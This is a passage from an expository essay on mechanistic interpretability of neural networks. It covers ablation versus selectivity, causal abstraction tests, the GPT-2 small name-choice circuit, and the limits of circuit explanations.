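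These experiments used models that are now several years old, and where to edit a current model would have to be tested separately. But in any model, showing that restoring a part restores an answer doesn't show that changing that part is the best way to change the answer.

### Selective parts and important parts

Researchers often choose which part to disable by its selectivity, but a selective part isn't necessarily important to the network's output. Suppose a network decides between "cat" and "dog" using two units. The first has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network multiplies it by 0.1. The second has an activity of 5 for cats and 4 for dogs, and the network multiplies it by 1. The first unit is perfectly selective but shifts the decision by only 0.1, while the second shifts it by 1 despite responding almost as strongly to dogs as to cats.

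In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues found something similar in real networks, most of which were built to recognize images. A unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicted how much the network's performance suffered when the unit was removed. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alish Dipani and Apurva Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly in artificial networks. They also cite a 2020 study by David Bau and colleagues, who found that manipulating some units that responded to recognizable concepts did change the network's behaviour. So some selective units matter, but we can't identify them by their selectivity.

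The microprocessor shows that a part can be selective without having a relevant function. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they knew that none of the five they plotted directly helped set it. They think the transistors probably responded to differences between stages of the game. A part's output can mislead us in the same way. Many of the parts that Ahmad and colleagues studied promote words like "true" or "false", yet in the intact model some of these had no effect on the answer and others worked against it.

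### What exact control fixes

Artificial networks remove several of the difficulties that neuropsychologists face. A stroke damages whatever the blocked vessel supplied, but a researcher can disable one attention head and leave its neighbours untouched. Researchers also don't have to assume universality within a single model, because they can test both kinds of damage on the same network instead of comparing two patients, such as HM and KF. Han and colleagues found a double dissociation in one model by disabling its language neurons and, separately, its reasoning neurons. The network also doesn't relearn the task between the damage and the test, and the researcher can undo the damage and try again with a different replacement value or a second part removed.

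Subtractivity is still a problem. The ablation adds no new components, but the remaining ones receive different input, so we measure the effect of losing the part together with their response to the loss. Researchers can separate these effects better in a neural network than neuroscientists can in a brain, for example by holding the later parts at their normal activity during the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this with the heads that their method picked out as backups in the name task. When those heads could no longer respond to the removal of the name movers, the right name's lead fell sharply. The experiment shows how much the model had relied on their response, but researchers had to suspect those heads before they could run it.

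More precise interventions also don't improve the choice of behaviours to test. Jonas and Kording could remove any transistor perfectly and repeat the experiment as often as they liked, but they still found transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game would have shown that some of them were not. To learn that one of them carries a digit in addition, they would have needed to suspect it and test the transistor with different sums.

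## What more is needed before we can say "implements"?

A researcher can discover that a part matters without any theory of what it does, as Jonas and Kording did with the Donkey Kong transistors. To find out what the part computes, someone has to propose a computation and then run a test that the proposal could fail.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. At the computational level, we say what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, we say what steps it takes and how it represents what it works on. At the implementation level, we say which physical parts carry out the steps. If a cash register and a child with a pencil both total a bill by adding digits and carrying, they differ only at the implementation level.

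The claim "this circuit implements addition" connects the first level to the third and skips the algorithm. That omission matters because the small network that added numbers by combining angles gives the same answers as a network that adds and carries, but its parts do different jobs.

### Location without a computation

Many interpretability researchers stop once they have located the parts that affect a behaviour, and Vilas and colleagues argue that this leaves the mechanism incomplete. They point to speech research, where neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood them much better once someone proposed the steps of the computation. For language models, they sketch a fuller account of how a model might recall a fact:

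1. **The task.** A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. Given the first two, the model has to supply the third.
2. **The algorithm.** The model raises the scores of things associated with the subject and of things associated with the relation, then picks the highest total. "France" might favour Paris, wine and the euro, while "capital" might favour Paris, Rome and Tokyo, so Paris wins.
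3. **The basic operation.** The model looks things up in a memory made of paired vectors. When the input matches the first vector of a pair, the model adds the second to its activity.
4. **The parts.** Neurons can serve as these pairs, because each one responds to a pattern and then adds a fixed direction.

This account may be wrong, but it makes predictions that a list of important layers does not. Some neurons should respond strongly to "France", and the directions they add should raise the scores of French things. Vilas and colleagues want such predictions to face severe tests, which the account would probably fail if the mechanism were absent. A test is not severe if an untrained network would also pass it.

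Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its role is what it contributes to the computation. Anyone who proposes a role should predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone. This is one of six principles in their paper. The others are to allow for the effects of the measuring method, treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, check that the model uses the information researchers can decode, work out how the parts depend on one another, and look for what stays the same across conditions, such as retraining.

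An experiment on mice shows why dependencies between parts need their own tests. While a mouse waits to move, activity in an area of motor cortex in each hemisphere predicts which movement it will make. Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area on one side, and its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the waiting period ended. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

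### Testing an algorithm against a network

The principles don't say how to measure the fit between a proposed algorithm and a network. Causal abstraction does. The researcher treats both as sets of variables that affect one another, and checks whether matching interventions have matching results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*:

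1. Propose an algorithm. Perhaps the network first computes *s* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *s* + *z*.
2. Propose a map from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Perhaps a certain location holds *s*.
3. Intervene on the algorithm. Give it 1, 2, 3, but replace *s* with the value it would have for 4, 5, 6. The output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
4. Intervene on the network. Give it 1, 2, 3, but replace the activity at the location with its activity for 4, 5, 6. See whether the output is 12.
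5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

An interchange intervention replaces a value with the one it takes on another input. In the network this is activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact answer, not just that it will change.

The pair in this example would be a poor choice for a real test. Since 4, 5 and 6 are each 3 more than 1, 2 and 3, the prediction is 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. Taking the replacement from 2, 6, 5 instead separates the possibilities:

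| What the location holds | Output with activity from 4, 5, 6 | Output with activity from 2, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 9 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 7 |
| The total | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree / pairs tested

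A network can give only correct answers and still not fully match a proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that was right for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The researchers tested two of the algorithm's intermediate variables on all 16 ordered pairs of these combinations. The network disagreed with the algorithm in 6 of the 32 tests, for a score of 81.25%.

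A variable doesn't need its own neuron. Suppose one neuron's activity is *s* + 2*z* and another's is 2*s* − *z*, and the network calculates its output as (3 × first + second) / 5. For the input 1, 2, 3 the activities are 9 and 3, and for 4, 5, 6 they are 21 and 12. Copying only the first neuron's activity from the second run into the first gives an output of 13.2, and copying only the second neuron's gives 7.8, so neither neuron represents *s* by itself. But *s* lies along the direction (1, 2). If we change the activity along that direction alone, raising *s* from 3 to 9 and leaving *z* at 3, both neurons go to 15 and the output is 12, the correct sum of *s* and *z*.

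Researchers usually find such directions by distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation of the activity until swapping some of the rotated coordinates reproduces the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied it to a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4 they could locate *x*, *y* and *z* separately, and by layer 11 only the total. In between, every partial sum fitted only some of the inputs. *x* + *y* fitted the most, probably because the model has no access to *z* when it processes *y*. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, so it would be wrong to say they implement any one of these algorithms.

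The hypothesis that some location holds the total, which the network then outputs, scored 100% at every layer. The first layer can score 100% without having added the numbers, because if a location contains everything relevant about the input, swapping its activity makes the network output the other input's sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial. A high score is impressive only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have turned out wrong.

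The method can also distinguish between networks. Geiger and colleagues used difficult sentences with words like "every" and "not" to test two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one based on BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm from logic. The other was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

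The best-known attempt to explain a whole behaviour of a language model concerns indirect object identification, the name task from earlier sections. Given "When Mary and John went to the park, John threw a ball to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. (That is a lenient measure, since some third word may score higher than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.)

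They proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one left over. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of the classes carry out the main steps:

| Step | Heads | What Wang and colleagues tested directly | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that "John" is repeated | Duplicate-token heads, and induction heads fed by previous-token heads | The heads attended as expected in sequences of random tokens | Whether their weights fit the proposed operations |
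| Steer attention away from "John" | Inhibition heads | Replacing their signal made the name movers attend more to "John" | Why they attend to the second "John" |
| Copy the remaining name | Name movers | Fed a name, each put it among its top five tokens over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head | The effect of the layers of neurons |

The other two classes are the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, and the backup heads.

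One experiment shows how to go from knowing that a component matters to knowing what it does. The heads that detect the repetition might send the inhibition heads either the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output from sentences that signalled a different position. The drop in Mary's lead over John was at least 88% as large as the drop from replacing the inhibition heads' output. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. So these heads mainly send a position, whereas ablating them would have shown only that they matter.

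The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with an average, and the circuit kept 87% of Mary's lead. But they left all the layers of neurons running, and the model can't do the task when they disable all but the first. The circuit therefore depends on parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover.

Keeping most of the lead is also too easy a test, because a circuit can pass it while leaving out parts that the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or negative name movers came even closer to the full model's lead than the larger one did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removals should affect both equally, and they did when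 the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two leads differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire original lead of 3.56.

They also used the proposed algorithm to predict when the model would make mistakes. If a sentence in between mentions Mary again, both names appear twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. The model then favored the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence that the model detects repetition. But it still favored Mary more than three quarters of the time, which the algorithm doesn't explain, so it must also use something else.

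Later researchers revised several details. The name movers also copy colours. Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative name movers keep the model from committing too strongly to one answer, but these heads suppress copying in general. Wang's group had also suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, but self-repair also occurs in models trained without it. The sequence of detecting a repetition, inhibiting attention and copying has held up better than the labels, and Merullo and colleagues found much the same sequence in GPT-2 medium. It seems fair to say that these heads implement those three steps for sentences of this kind, but not that the model uses only these heads.

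### Several explanations can fit one network

Several algorithms can pass a causal test on the same network. Suppose three neurons have activities equal to *x*, *y* and *z*, and the network outputs their sum in one step, without computing any partial sum. To test whether it computes *x* + *y* first, we replace the activity along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the activity along that direction from another input. If the original input is 1, 2, 3 and the replacement comes from 2, 6, 5, the neurons' activities become 3.5, 4.5 and 3. The output is 11, which matches the predicted (2 + 6) + 3, and the prediction would hold for every other pair of inputs too. But "*y* + *z* first" and "*x* + *z* first" also score 100%, using the directions (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

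Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found ambiguity of every kind they tested for:

- Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could pass the causal test on the same network.
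- One algorithm could match different parts of a network.

One circuit can have two interpretations. A neuron that switches on when either of its inputs is on computes "or" if we take "on" to mean true, but "and" if we take "on" to mean false.

A large model may be less ambiguous in one respect, because it does many things and each may help researchers rule out a rival explanation. But it also has far more candidate circuits, and nobody can check them all.

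Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Under reasonable assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if the map between them may be arbitrarily complex, because the map can do the computation itself. Suppose a layer only stores the numbers 1 and 2. A powerful enough map could read both, add them, and then "set the sum to 9" by overwriting them with 4 and 5. The network would pass the test even though the map did the addition. Krickel's triviality problem for brain mechanisms is similar, since there too we learn little from a match if every hypothesis has one.

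Finding a circuit can also take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, too many to try one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network is NP-hard, both for a single input and for all inputs. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly the smallest is also hard.

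Adolfi and colleagues' proof concerns the worst case. They constructed networks in which finding the circuit would solve a problem known to be hard, such as finding a large group of people who all know one another. Networks that learn from data might be easier, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for restrictions that make the problem manageable. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. But the result does show that being able to see and change everything in a network doesn't necessarily make it easy to explain. Wang and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they tested completeness, because there were too many sets of heads to try them all.

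### What can narrow the choice

The most common reply to Sutter's theorem is to restrict which maps are allowed, usually to linear ones. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, used linear maps onto a few dimensions. Linear maps can't do complicated calculations, but using them assumes that models store variables along directions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information.

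A linear map can still perform part of the computation itself, as it did in the three-neuron network, where it supplied the partial sums. Testing rival hypotheses at the same location helps detect this. In that network, we can also swap *x* alone and get the output we would expect if the network stored *x* separately. We couldn't do this if the layer had already merged *x* and *y* into a sum. Pîslar and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that the early layers of GPT-2 small had not done any addition. Another check is to run the search on an untrained network. If it scores just as well there, the map is probably performing the computation.

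Researchers can also test whether the match generalizes to new inputs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores each map on interventions not used to fit it. A map that has only memorized the training pairs will fail this test, but one that has learned to add will pass, so the test doesn't replace the restriction. Changing the *kind* of input, as Wang and colleagues did when they repeated both names, is a harder test for the algorithm.

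*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence often fits several explanations, and proposes claiming only what they all share. Researchers should state what quantity they want to know, which interventions they may use to find it, and which explanations those interventions can't tell apart. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can show from that data that a feature represents sentiment alone. Researchers would need texts in which one changes without the other.

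Joshi and colleagues also sort claims into three levels: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other on average, and that changing one would have changed the other in this particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as belonging to a higher level than the method supported. That share depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

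They place claims that a component is necessary at the third level and regard them as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a single component and a single prompt, because a researcher can disable the component and rerun the prompt. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, since later parts of the network may respond to the loss.

Before saying that a component implements a step, a researcher should name the step and the inputs it applies to, decide in advance what kind of map to use, and show that the component passes tests it would fail if the main rival explanations were true. Even then, the claim covers only that step, not the whole capability.

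### Can people understand the explanation of a large model?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the search for mechanisms will succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of a modern model, whose weights take up terabytes. If it could, a much smaller program should have been able to do the same job. They also argue that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which often carry the most risk.

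In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding a set of components involved in one task, but these components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. The name circuit has the same weakness, since its algorithm accounts for ordinary sentences much better than for sentences that repeat both names.

The argument about length is strongest against explaining a whole model at once. A single behaviour may have a short explanation even if the model doesn't, as the formula for modular addition shows. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that looking for mechanisms is reductionist, because a mechanism can consist of large parts. Meteorologists explain rain by the interaction of large parts such as fronts and pressure systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and an account of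 how these patterns affect one another would also be a mechanistic explanation.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason to expect that explanations exist. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activity layer by layer, a stricter standard than giving the same outputs. They add that an explanation's purpose determines how precise it should be.

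A description can be shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to understand. The model's own weights may already be such a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a related problem: a model might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Their principle of explanatory optimism holds that most of what matters in a model's behaviour is understandable, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

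Hendrycks and Hiscott may therefore be right to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model, but a claim about one step doesn't depend on whether they are. For example, the name movers in GPT-2 small copy the names they attend to, even if no one can explain the rest of the model.
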